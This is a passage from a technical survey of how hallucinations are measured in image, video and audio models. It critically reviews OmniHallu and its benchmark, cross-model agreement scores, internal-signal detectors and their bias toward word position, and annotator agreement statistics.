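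4. GPT-5.2 receives the vote and each expert's verdict, evidence and confidence. It then gives the final verdict with a reason, so it can overrule the majority.

| Medium | Experts |
| --- | --- |
| Image | Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector, for objects; Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1 for attributes, relations and events |
| Video | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and VideoLLaMA3 |
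| Sound | Qwen2-Audio-7B, GAMA and SALMONN |

For video, GPT-4.1 first turns each claim into a question that directs the experts to the relevant part of the clip. For example, "The dog jumps off the sofa after the man opens the door" might become "Does the dog jump before or after the man opens the door?"

If GPT-4.1 fails to extract a claim, any error in that claim goes unchecked. On 300 samples, it extracted 96% of the claims that people listed for images, 92% for video and 89% for sound.

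Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributes. Using one expert instead of three lowered macro F1 by 5.1–5.9 points, depending on the task. Skipping the step that splits the text into claims lowered it by 6.6–7.9 points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the quality of this split is the main bottleneck. But the test grades every claim separately, so a system that judges the whole text at once is bound to do badly.

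### The benchmark

OmniHallu-Bench has 10,000 samples, of which 60% are captions and 40% are generated media. Image samples make up 50% of the total, video 30% and audio 20%. The average number of claims per sample ranges from 3.1 for audio generated from a prompt to 5.6 for video captions.

Three annotators checked that the claims matched the text, then labelled each claim as hallucinated or not. A sample stayed in the benchmark only if all three agreed, which removed 24.3% of the original samples, or about 3,200. Before this filtering, agreement corrected for chance was 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for sound.

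Removing disputed samples gives clean labels but also makes the test easier, because cases people disagree on are probably hard for a program too. OmniHallu's accuracy on image captions is about 83%. If the same share of image-caption samples were removed, and the system would have judged only 60% of the claims in those samples correctly, its accuracy on the full set would have been about 77%.

Like the procedure, the benchmark overlooks content added to generated media, such as a parrot the prompt didn't request, although the definition of hallucination covers such additions. The annotators labelled only the prompt's claims for these media, so the benchmark can't measure how often the procedure misses additions.

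For the same reason, the benchmark's higher hallucination rate for generation (48.1%, compared with 39.2% for comprehension) doesn't show that models invent more when they generate media. The generation rate covers requests that the media did not fulfil, while the comprehension rate covers unsupported statements in captions. The rate also depends on the prompts, and for generated video it rose from 23.2% for short prompts with one action to 40.3% for long ones with four or more.

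Another problem is that some experts judge their own captions. In each medium, three of the four models that wrote the captions also serve as experts. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and then score all the captions, including their own. Even after the researchers adjusted the scores for judge strictness and caption quality, all 12 models favoured their own captions. The bias was strongest in InternVL2.5-8B, a small relative of one of OmniHallu's experts.

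Those models rated whole captions, whereas OmniHallu's experts answer narrower questions, so the bias may be weaker here. Voting should also weaken it, since Koyama and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced the bias. But the model that wrote the caption still has one of the three votes on many claims, and Yang and colleagues don't report results separately for each captioning model. The older benchmark MHaluBench avoided this problem for captions because none were written by the models that UniHD used as judges.

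### How much of the gain comes from GPT-5.2

In their main results, Yang and colleagues use GPT-5.2 for the final verdict, while the older methods run on other models. They also tested their system with GPT-4.1 in that role. The table gives macro F1. The older method is UniHD with GPT-4.1 for images, and Self-Check, in which a single model checks the claims without tools, for video and sound.

| Task | Best older method | OmniHallu with GPT-4.1 | OmniHallu with GPT-5.2 |
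| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image to text | 78.9 | 78.4 | 83.0 |
| Text to image | 78.5 | 76.8 | 81.8 |
| Video to text | 70.1 | 71.8 | 77.1 |
| Text to video | 68.4 | 69.9 | 75.6 |
| Audio to text | 66.3 | 67.6 | 74.1 |
| Text to audio | 65.3 | 67.2 | 73.4 |

With GPT-4.1, OmniHallu does slightly worse than UniHD on both image tasks, so its published lead on images depends on the stronger model. It still leads by 1.3–1.9 points on video and sound, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the design itself helps.

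That may be right, but the methods being compared used different models. The older method for video used only Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the one for sound used only Qwen2-Audio-7B, while OmniHallu used both of those models, two more experts and GPT-4.1. A fairer test for video would also have GPT-4.1 check the claims alone.

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 adds 4.5–6.6 points, about as much as going from one expert to three, and the gain is largest for sound. Yang and colleagues suggest that a better reasoning model makes better use of weak or ambiguous evidence. GPT-5.2 might also be better at guessing which claims are false from their wording alone, much as models can answer many questions about pictures they have not seen. Running the final judge without the experts' reports would show how much of its score comes from guessing.

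Small differences in these results deserve little weight. On all four video and audio tasks, OmniHallu's published accuracy is higher than both its recall on hallucinated claims and its recall on the other claims. Accuracy is a weighted average of those two recalls, so the three figures can't all come from the same count of claims. The excess is at most 0.4 points, too small to change the broad pattern but about as large as UniHD's lead on image captions.

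In every column, scores are highest for images, lower for video and lowest for sound. This doesn't prove that sound is harder to check, because the audio experts are far smaller than the vision experts, which have more than 70 billion parameters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the large video experts with versions of 7–8 billion parameters, macro F1 fell from 76.6 to 62.5 for video captions and from 74.8 to 59.3 for generated video, both well below the results for sound. The drop also shows that a strong final judge can't make up for poor experts.

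OmniHallu scores 0.7–1.5 points higher on captions than on generated media. On its own benchmark, UniHD scored higher on generated images (85.8) than on text about images (81.6). Chen, Wang and colleagues say UniHD did better on generated images because prompts are structured and produce more uniform pictures than real photos. Yang and colleagues say OmniHallu did better on captions because their claims can be checked directly against the source. Each explanation fits its own data, so neither kind of output seems easier to check in general.

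In every medium, objects are easiest to check, followed by attributes, events and relations. Yang and colleagues examined 50 of the system's mistakes on each task. For images, the system mostly missed small or hidden objects and subtle differences in attributes. For video, it confused the order of events, missed actions that happened between two others or accepted a wrong cause. For sound, it failed to separate overlapping noises, and voting did not help when all three experts made the same mistake.

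### The small verifier

The full system takes about 15 seconds and $0.12 per sample, compared with 12 seconds and $0.08 for UniHD and 3 seconds and $0.02 for Self-Check. To reduce the time and cost, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge claims by itself. It answers "supported", "unsupported" or "abstain". The system accepts a "supported" or "unsupported" verdict if its probability is above 0.85, and otherwise sends the claim to the experts.

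Training rewarded the small model for matching the human label and, to a lesser extent, the experts' consensus, and penalized it for overconfidence when the experts disagreed. Removing the consensus reward lowered macro F1 by 7.4 points, while removing the human-label reward lowered it by 4.7. The model therefore relies heavily on imitating the experts and may have learned some of their mistakes. Removing the overconfidence penalty had little effect on macro F1 but made calibration much worse, raising the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 4 to 15 points. Calibration matters because the filter uses the model's confidence to decide which claims can skip the experts.

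| How the system uses the small model | Macro F1 | Samples that need the experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 78.9 | none |
| As a filter before the experts | 80.5 | 34.2% |
| To reweight the experts' votes | 83.2 | all |

As a filter, it lowers the time to about 6 seconds and the cost to about $0.05. Yang and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as minimal, but the filter's 80.5 is higher than the full system's average of 77.5 over the six tasks, probably because the two figures cover different tasks. Qwen2.5-VL takes images and video but not sound, and the full system averages 79.4 on the four image and video tasks. Yang and colleagues don't say which tasks the filter's result includes, so the savings may not extend to sound.

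The reported number of calls to other models also looks too low. It falls from 5–8 per sample to 1.7–2.8, almost exactly 34.2% of the original. But GPT-4.1 has to extract the claims from every sample before the small model can judge them, and counting one extraction call per sample gives about 2.4–3.4.

### One answer with text, a picture and speech

OmniHallu produces a separate result for each task, and each sample has only one kind of output. But a single answer can combine several kinds of output. For example, Patel and colleagues wrote a request for a video of crochet patterns, still images of them and the pronunciation of "crochet".

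Suppose a user photographs a recipe card for a walnut cake and asks for the recipe typed out, a picture of the finished cake and a spoken shopping list. The written recipe contains 20 claims and the spoken list 6. The card specifies 4 things that the picture should show, including white icing and walnuts on top. Two assistants make three errors each:

| | Text | Picture | Speech | Pooled rate | Average of the three | Worst modality |
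| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant A | 1/20 | 2/4 | 0/6 | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Assistant B | 3/20 | 0/4 | 0/6 | 10% | 5% | 15% |

The pooled rate, the claim-level rate for the whole answer, is the same for both assistants, even though half of what A's picture should show is wrong. The text supplies 20 of the 30 claims, so it dominates the result. The pooled rate also counts an error twice if it appears in both the written recipe and the shopping list.

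Averaging the three rates gives each medium equal weight. Patel and colleagues score correctness this way. In the crochet request, three criteria concern the video, one the images and one the pronunciation. If only the images fail, pooling the criteria would give 4/5, or 80%, but averaging by medium gives 2/3, or 67%. They also give a missing medium a score of zero. A hallucination rate has no such penalty, so assistant A could improve its results by leaving out the picture. Its pooled rate would fall to 1/26, or about 4%, and its worst modality would be the text, at 5%.

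Reporting the worst modality's error rate makes sense if one bad part makes the whole answer useless, but it exaggerates errors in short outputs. Suppose every claim has a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. With 20 claims in the text, 4 in the picture and 6 in the speech, the worst modality's error rate would exceed 15% about 70% of the time, because a single error in the picture or the speech is enough.

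None of these rules weights errors by importance. If B's three errors are wrong quantities of flour, sugar and baking powder, the cake will fail, whereas the wrong icing in A's picture does little harm. It is therefore safest to report separate figures with their counts (1/20, 2/4 and 0/6), so that readers can apply their own weights and see how few claims some of the rates rest on. Separate figures also avoid mixing the unsupported statements counted in text and speech with the missing or wrong things counted in pictures.

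Scoring each part separately still misses contradictions between the parts. If a smudge hides the type of sugar on the card, the recipe might include brown sugar and the shopping list white sugar. Neither claim can be verified, but the contradiction leaves the user not knowing which sugar to buy. Patel and colleagues don't check for such contradictions, because a judge would have to handle more combinations of media than the tested models do.

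Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *UniM*, do score how well the parts fit together. Their benchmark has 31,026 items in seven modalities, including computer code and 3D models. For correctness, they turn every output into caption-like text, so that one language model can compare the whole answer with a reference. The result is then adjusted for quality:

combined score = correctness × (0.7 + 0.3 × quality)

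Poor quality can lower an answer's score by at most 30%, and a picture of the wrong thing scores zero regardless of its quality. Coherence is a separate score, weighted 80% on consistency of content and structure and 20% on consistency of style.

Both figures correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.97 and 0.96, but Li and colleagues chose the weights to match human ratings, which may have inflated the correlations. Converting everything to text also adds a source of error. If the captioning step fails to note that the walnuts are missing, or describes walnuts that aren't there, the judge can't detect the mistake.

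A single average can hide large differences between media. On *IntReal* (2026), a benchmark for answers that mix text and images, no model does well on every measure. The commercial model NanoBanana2 leads on text and on the look of its images, but the best open models do better on image variety and fidelity to the context. The open models' largest gap is in text.

*OmniConfess* (Rong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniHalluBench, a benchmark unrelated to the similarly named OmniHallu-Bench. It tests a method for correcting hallucinations rather than detecting them, and all of its outputs are text. Its 3,540 examples were the hardest for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro among 5,900 taken from six existing data sets.

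The average F1 across the six data sets combines two different measures. For three data sets, it is the F1 of yes/no or similar judgements, and for the other three, it measures how many words an answer shares with a reference. The unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores 95.1 on medical questions and 19.4 on audio-visual captions. Rong and colleagues note that writing "person" where the reference has "man" lowers the word-overlap score, so 19.4 doesn't mean that four fifths of the model's captions are invented.

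OmniHallu's table includes MAD, an existing correction method, but reports it on only two of the six data sets. On those two, MAD averages 44.8 and the model without any correction averages 44.7. MAD looks seriously harmful in the table because the uncorrected model's listed average, 54.8, also includes the other four data sets.

### Equal rates, unequal reliability

Even when two media have the same measured rate, their true rates can differ, because the verifier makes more mistakes in one than in the other. OmniHallu's published recall figures show how much this can matter:

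| | Image captions | Sound captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims that it flags | 81.3% | 72.1% |
| Supported claims that it wrongly flags | 17.3% | 26.6% |
| True rate if it reports 30% | about 20% | about 7.5% |

The last row is calculated from the first two. If t is the true rate, the measured rate for image captions is 0.813t + 0.173(1 − t), which equals 0.30 when t is about 0.20. For sound captions, most of the reported 30% would be false alarms. These results are rough because they assume that the benchmark's error rates also apply to new material. Even so, a model with equal scores for images and sound may invent far more about images.

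Verifiers also differ in which media they judge most reliably, so no single ranking of media can serve as a general correction. OmniHallu is most accurate on images. In a trial by Patel and colleagues, a language-model judge agreed with people least often on images, at 66.5%, and most often on video, at 74.4%. After correction for chance, agreement was highest for audio. The task was different, though, because that judge graded generated media against written criteria and passed an output only if it met all of them. Correcting each rate therefore requires the error rates of its own verifier, measured on the same medium and the same kind of task.

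## Scores that do not check claims against the input

Checking every claim against an image or recording takes time, and the verifier makes mistakes. Some researchers therefore look for indirect signs of hallucination. A description may be suspect because other models describe the same input differently, because it is far from any acceptable answer, or because of the model's internal activity while generating it.

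### Agreement between models

SelfCheckGPT, an older method for text, has a model answer the same request several times and checks whether the answers agree, because a model that invents a detail may invent a different one next time. It misses any mistake that the model repeats.

*CrossCheckGPT* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's output with the output of other models, on the assumption that independent systems rarely invent the same thing. The explicit version has three steps:

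1. Several "evidence models" describe the same input, ten times each in the image and video tests.
2. A language model compares each sentence of the tested description with each evidence description and decides whether the evidence supports it.
3. The sentence's score is the share of evidence descriptions that do not support it. The tested model's score is the average over all its sentences and all inputs, and lower is better.

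Suppose three evidence models each describe the photo of the dog on the red sofa twice, and one of the six descriptions mentions a cat. The sentence "A dog sits on a sofa" scores 0, and "A cat sleeps on the floor" scores 5/6. If the tested model also correctly mentions a small tear in the sofa that none of the six descriptions include, that sentence scores 1. The true detail scores worse than the invented cat because the method can't distinguish an unusual observation from a false one.

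Evidence models can also carry different weights, depending on how consistent each one is with itself:

weight of model j ∝ e^(−s_j / T)

Here s_j is the model's SelfCheckGPT score and T is a constant. When T is 0.1, a model that scores 0.2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that scores 0.4. The formula gives more weight to models that answer consistently, whether or not their answers are true.

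In the implicit version, each evidence model receives the input and a sentence from the tested description, then lists possible errors. A language model turns each list into a yes-or-no verdict, and the score is the weighted share of evidence models that found an error. This version does check the text against the input. The evidence models act as verifiers, much like OmniHallu's experts, except that they judge whole sentences.

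The implicit version has the best published result. Two people labelled 3,237 facts in nine models' descriptions of 30 images, and Sun, Manakul and colleagues ranked the models by each model's share of errors. The table shows how closely each method matched that ranking and how well its scores tracked human labels for individual images.

| Method | Correlation with the human ranking | Correlation for individual images |
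| --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit, weighted | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Explicit, weighted | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| UniHD | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| SelfCheckGPT | −0.10 | 0.21 |

With nine models, a rank correlation of 0.98 means the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbours. The correlation for individual images is much lower, so the score is better for comparing how much models invent than for finding wrong descriptions. It also agreed less with other rankings. For example, the implicit version had a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking by CHAIR, the caption score that matches object names.

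### Agreement about sound and video

Sun, Manakul and colleagues built AVHalluBench, a set of 175 video clips that last 14 seconds on average. About half contain speech and a third contain music. Annotators wrote separate descriptions of what each clip shows and what it sounds like.

When a model receives a video with its soundtrack, each sentence gets two scores. One comes from the evidence models' descriptions of the sound and the other from their descriptions of the picture. The method keeps the lower score:

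C = min(C_audio, C_visual)

The rule takes the minimum because a true sentence may have support in only one stream, but this also lets some errors through. If the evidence models describe a silent dog in the picture as barking, "A dog barks" gets a low score whatever the soundtrack contains. The rule can also give a true sentence a high score. "A man does a skateboard trick while a voice explains it" needs both streams, so neither set of descriptions may fully support it, and it would then score 1 on both.

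To test the method on video, the researchers compared its rankings with those from RefCheck, which follows the same procedure but uses the annotators' descriptions as evidence. The abstract describes the resulting 89% as a correlation with human judgements, but no people judged the models' outputs.

| Method | Picture, 10 systems | Sound, 9 systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit, weighted | 0.89 | 0.72 |
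| SelfCheckGPT | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Implicit, weighted | 0.54 | 0.40 |

For descriptions of the picture, comparing different models ranked the systems hardly better than SelfCheckGPT did. The gain was larger for individual videos, where the correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for SelfCheckGPT. The implicit version did best on images but worst here. Sun, Manakul and colleagues recommend the explicit version for tasks on which models often disagree with themselves and the implicit one for the rest. They base this on four tasks, and models rarely disagreed with themselves on only one of them, images.

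RefCheck's references may also favour one of the tested models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the annotators worked from drafts by that model and GPT-4V.

Accurate descriptions of the same video also differ from each other. For 39 videos with more than one annotator, GPT-4 split the descriptions into facts and checked them against another annotator's description, which supported only 62% of the facts about the picture and 65% of those about the sound. Most of the remaining facts were missing from the second description. By that measure, 38% of a careful person's statements about the picture would lack support. Gemini 1.5 Pro's explicit score on silent videos was 32%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts facts and the other counts sentences, but they show why an explicit score is not a hallucination rate.

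Agreement is especially hard to interpret when models can guess a sound from the picture. Adding the picture lowered the explicit score for sound descriptions from 67% to 35% for the model FAVOR and from 68% to 41% for the model Video-LLaMA. Sun, Manakul and colleagues suggest that the picture helps a model identify the source of a sound, which is plausible. But Selvakumar and colleagues found that models often report sounds they only inferred from the picture, and models that make the same inference will agree with each other.

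### When models share mistakes

Suppose each of three evidence models wrongly reports a fork in 10% of food photos that contain no fork. If their mistakes are independent, all three report a fork in 0.1% of those photos (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all make their mistakes on the same photos, all three report a fork in 10%. Each model is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, requiring all three to agree doesn't prevent any of these errors.

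Models that learned from the same web pages are likely to have learned the same associations, such as forks with plates of food. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a very large collection of web images for photos in which a model reports an object that is absent. They tested 380 objects with questions such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" They first found images for which the model answered "yes" but an object detector did not find the object. They then checked whether similar photos also misled the model.

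The search produced more than 950,000 images in about 19,000 groups. One model falsely identified ptarmigans, which are mountain birds, in photos of mountainsides, and leopards in photos of beads. The researchers selected the images for their effect on three models, but the images also caused errors in seven others, including the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. A detector rather than a person screened the images, so a few may contain the object that the models identified.

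These results are a bigger problem for the implicit version than for the explicit one. In the implicit version, the evidence models receive the sentence about the ptarmigan and have to classify it as right or wrong, which is close to the question Augustin and colleagues asked. In the explicit version, an evidence model has to mention the ptarmigan unprompted.

Text models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on benchmark questions that both had answered wrongly. The two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of results and 42% on another, at least roughly double the baseline rate. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Because more accurate models also agreed more often, replacing weak evidence models with strong ones may make their errors less independent.

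*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and lists overlapping training data as one possible cause. The correlations are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. A surprising outcome therefore gives all the models similar errors even if they reached their forecasts independently.

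Sun, Manakul and colleagues found a related bias in their own method. They scored biographies written by Vicuna, which is built on Llama 2, and by Mistral, and varied the evidence models. Lower scores are better.

| Evidence models | Vicuna | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four built on Llama 2 | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Four built on Mistral | 45.0% | 41.8% |
| All eight | 44.8% | 44.9% |

Each model scored better when models from its own family supplied the evidence. Mixing families nearly removed this difference, but it can't remove an error that all the families learned from the same data. Sun, Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data or a common starting model may lead evidence models to make similar mistakes. Their weighting of the evidence models doesn't correct for this, so four near-copies of one model count as four independent sources.

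In tests on text, *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) found that, for many groups of different models, checking agreement across the group's answers detected hallucinations substantially better than checking agreement among a single model's answers.

### Distance from acceptable answers

Sarkar and Das start from a set of acceptable answers, which under their loose definition of hallucination includes plausible but unverified ones, and measure how an output relates to it. Their "semantic distortion" score can be written as

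score(x) = max(0, ln q(x*) − ln p(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives answer x, and x* is the acceptable answer nearest to x in meaning (or x itself, if x is acceptable). The function q is the model's distribution with all unacceptable answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 1. The full formula also smooths both probabilities by spreading some probability between similar answers and mixing in a small amount of a fixed distribution so that no answer has a probability of zero.

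The idea is that a hallucinated answer should be much less probable than the acceptable answer closest to it. But models can be confidently wrong. Suppose the photo shows a young dog and the question is which animal it is. The acceptable answers are "dog" and "puppy", but the model favours "cat". With negligible smoothing, the scores are:

| Answer | p(x) | Nearest acceptable answer | q(x*) | Score |
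| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dog" | 0.2 | "dog" | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| "puppy" | 0.1 | "puppy" | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| "cat" | 0.7 | "dog" | 0.67 | 0 |

The wrong answer gets a perfect score, and both right answers look like hallucinations.

Without smoothing, every acceptable answer scores ln(1/P), whatever the probabilities, where P is the total probability of all acceptable answers. In the example, P is 0.3, so the score is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. An acceptable answer therefore scores zero only if the model never gives a wrong one. A wrong answer scores higher than its nearest acceptable answer only if the model assigns it a lower probability, so the score mostly measures the model's confidence.

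In their conclusion, Sarkar and Das state that the score is zero on acceptable answers and positive on all others. Their own proof attaches a condition to each half of that claim, and the example meets neither condition. The score is zero on an acceptable answer only if

(acceptable probability near x) / (all probability near x) ≤ P

This condition requires that the answers most similar to a right answer be no more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. A good similarity measure would normally violate it by grouping right answers together. Smoothing so heavy that all answers blend into one would satisfy the condition, but wrong answers would then score zero as well. For wrong answers, the proof simply assumes an inequality that makes the score positive. The short version of the proof in the main text even implies a positive score on acceptable answers.

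In the published results, the new score still detects hallucinations better than three simpler confidence measures. The table gives AUROC for the new score and for the margin, the best of the three. The margin usually means the gap between the two most probable answers.

| Data set | Semantic distortion | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCO (image captions) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| VQAv2 (questions about images) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
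| AudioCaps (sound captions) | 0.80 | 0.77 |

These figures are hard to interpret because Sarkar and Das don't explain how they decided which outputs were hallucinated. The acceptable answers came either from the data sets or from a program. If the labels came from the same answers, the score was calculated using some of the information that determined the labels. The software also substitutes synthetic data when it can't load part of a data set, and they don't report whether this happened. Readers can't check from the paper alone, because it has a placeholder instead of a link to the code.

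Sarkar and Das call the score reference-free because it doesn't use the true distribution of correct answers. But it does use a list of acceptable answers, which is a kind of reference. The method treats a correct answer as unacceptable if the list omits it, and a complete list would be enough to identify hallucinated answers without the score.

The second part of the framework calculates an "energy". It represents the prompt and the output as vectors for text, image and sound, then adds up the mismatches within each medium, between pairs of media and across all three. Hallucination energy is the amount by which this total exceeds the total for acceptable answers. The formula sets it to zero for every answer in the acceptable set, so someone has to decide whether an answer is acceptable before calculating its hallucination energy.

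Sarkar and Das place limits on this energy using a graph that links similar items:

m × e^(−2τλ_max) × D ≤ energy ≤ M × e^(−2τλ_2) × D

D measures how far the output is from the acceptable answers on the graph. λ_2 and λ_max give the slowest and fastest rates at which differences fade as they spread through the graph, τ is how long they spread, and m and M are scale factors. Both limits fall towards zero as τ grows, which Sarkar and Das call a decay of hallucination energy. But τ is a setting of the scorer, and changing it does not change the output. The appendix also derives a weaker upper limit, M × D, which does not shrink as τ grows.

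The limits are too wide to tell systems apart. On COCO, one combination of models had a median energy of 1.92, with limits of 0.38 and 2.85. The medians of the other two combinations, 1.98 and 2.11, were well inside that range.

### Signals inside the model

Some detectors flag doubtful words using only information from the model generating the text. They need no second model or list of acceptable answers, so they are fast enough to run during generation. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested seven of them on captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 COCO photos, using CHAIR results as labels.

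One baseline uses neither the photo nor the meaning of the words. It scores each object's name by its position in the caption, treating later names as more likely to be hallucinated. A second version divides that position by the length of the caption.

| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVAR | attention to the image | 0.813 |
| PAS | attention to the caption so far | 0.812 |
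| Position divided by length | – | 0.805 |
| Position | – | 0.797 |
| GLSim | similarity between the word's internal representation and those of the image and prompt | 0.795 |
| Internal Confidence | how well the image's representation predicts the word | 0.762 |
| Contextual Lens | similarity between the representations of the word and parts of the image | 0.732 |
| Entropy | how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words | 0.719 |
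| Negative log likelihood | how improbable the chosen word was | 0.703 |

On average, position alone came within two points of the best detector. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by length beat all seven detectors. The internal signals were more useful for two newer models, where the best detector beat position alone by about 5 points on Qwen3-VL-8B and about 8 on Gemma-4-E4B.

A detector could match the baseline without relying on position, so the researchers edited the captions to test whether position affects the score. Suppose "There is a cat on the floor" is the sixth sentence. The first edit deletes the five sentences before it, which moves "cat" earlier but also removes their information. The second replaces those five sentences with generic text that doesn't describe the photo, which removes the same information but leaves "cat" in roughly the same place. Neither edit changes whether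 the photo contains a cat. If the suspicion score falls after the first edit but not after the second, the detector is responding to position.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the fall in score for PAS, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence didn't change because it uses only the image's representation. Of the two detectors based on output probabilities, entropy did not rate a word less likely to be hallucinated when the word moved forward, and negative log likelihood rated it more likely.

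SVAR measures attention to the image, but it also depends on a word's position in the caption, probably because a model has a fixed amount of attention to distribute. As the caption grows, more of that attention can go to earlier words instead of the image, whether or not the next word is true.

In another test, Chen, Yang and colleagues kept the captions and labels but replaced every photo with a plain grey image. A detector that depends on what the photo shows should then do no better than guessing. They measured performance with AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of objects that are hallucinated. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS kept almost all of their performance, Contextual Lens and GLSim dropped to just above guessing, and the other three detectors dropped to the level of guessing or below. For some other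 captioning models, a detector's scores depended on both position and the image.

The grey image also helped to separate two kinds of hallucination. If the model still predicts "cat" at the same point in the caption without the photo, the error probably comes from the preceding words. If the prediction changes, the photo contributed to the error. On errors that persisted without the photo, all five detectors that use attention or internal representations beat the two based on output probabilities, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On errors that changed without the photo, they had no general advantage, and some did worse by up to 0.11. Their lead in ordinary tests therefore comes from errors that the text alone could produce.

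An object's position in a caption helps predict whether it is hallucinated, partly because models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and small, uncertain ones later. Chen, Yang and colleagues reversed that order by asking for the smallest and least obvious objects first, as a blind user might. More hallucinations then came early in the caption, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B, the performance of SVAR and PAS fell nearly to chance. They compared only objects that appeared in both the original and new captions, so a different selection of objects doesn't explain the drop.

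Internal signals still contain useful information beyond position. The researchers trained a simple classifier on detector scores for LLaVA-1.5-13B and added the detectors in groups:

| Scores in the classifier | AUPRC |
| --- | --- |
| Position, SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + entropy and negative log likelihood | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS, the two best detectors on average, added no useful information beyond position. The two weakest raised the result by 0.05 even when added after all the others. Chen, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing any new detector with the position baseline and testing whether it responds to changes in the image.

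Long captions make position unusually informative. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on shorter answers, which average about ten words. Their benchmark labels each word in 9,000 answers that six models gave to the same 1,500 questions about images. The detectors included probes, small classifiers trained to recognise hallucinated words from a model's internal representations. The table gives word-level F1, averaged over five of the six models.

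| Detector | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Best score based on output probabilities | 25.8 |
| Best probes, trained on labelled answers from each model | 57.8 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, reading the image and the answer | 69.4 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, reading the image and the answer | 70.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol helped make the labels, which probably inflates its score. Gemini-3.8-Flash did not help make them and still beat the best probes by more than 11 points, so checking the answer against the image worked better than reading the internal signals of the model that wrote it.

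Probes also need labelled answers from each model, because different models represent the same words differently. To avoid labelling answers from every model, Shi and colleagues trained one probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B and translated other models' representations into LLaVA's. The probe scored 67.7 on LLaVA's own answers but only 47.8 on those of Qwen3.5-4B, the sixth model. GPT-6.1-sol scored 65.8 on the same Qwen answers.

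## How accurate the scores themselves are

Any test of a detector depends on its labels, and even careful people label some claims differently. The verifier, the reference labels and the choice of test items each add errors, some large enough to reverse a ranking.

### How often people agree

Like accuracy, raw agreement misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, corrects for this:

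kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the earlier example, people flag 20 of 100 claims, a verifier flags 25, and the two give the same verdict on 85. By chance, both would flag a claim 5% of the time (0.20 × 0.25) and both would pass it 60% of the time (0.80 × 0.75), so chance agreement is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A verifier that never flags anything would agree with people on 80 claims but have a kappa of zero.

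Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. With three people, an item scores 1 if all agree and 1/3 if one dissents. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of all verdicts. If three people are unanimous on 90 of 100 claims and 30% of all their verdicts are "unsupported", observed agreement is 0.93, chance agreement is 0.58 and kappa is 0.84.

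Reported values vary widely. The lowest value in the table comes from *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), for which two experts marked invented regions in 50 images. The value for text comes from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors for language models.

| What people judged | Source | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims about images | Yang and colleagues | 0.89 |
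| Claims about video | Yang and colleagues | 0.86 |
| Claims about sound | Yang and colleagues | 0.83 |
| Whether a text answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal | *The Illusion of Progress* | 0.80 |
| Hallucinations in synthetic speech | Zhou and colleagues (AlignDPO) | 0.78 |
| How a generated picture treats something the prompt mentions | Huang and colleagues | 0.68 |
| Which regions of an image are invented | Kim and colleagues (HalluGen) | 0.30 |

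Accuracy seems to depend more on the task than on the medium. The highest and lowest values are both for images, because judging a claim that has already been picked out is much easier than marking where invented content begins and ends.

Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. Two annotators who agree on 90% of items have a kappa of 0.80 if each flags half the items, but only 0.44 if each flags a tenth. Invented regions may cover only a small part of an image, which could explain some of HalluGen's low kappa.

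### What happens to disputed items

Dropping disputed items makes a test easier than real use, as it did for OmniHallu's benchmark. When two annotators gave incompatible labels to 588 of 2,841 generated pictures, Huang and colleagues published those pictures as a separate set, so others can still test a judge on them.

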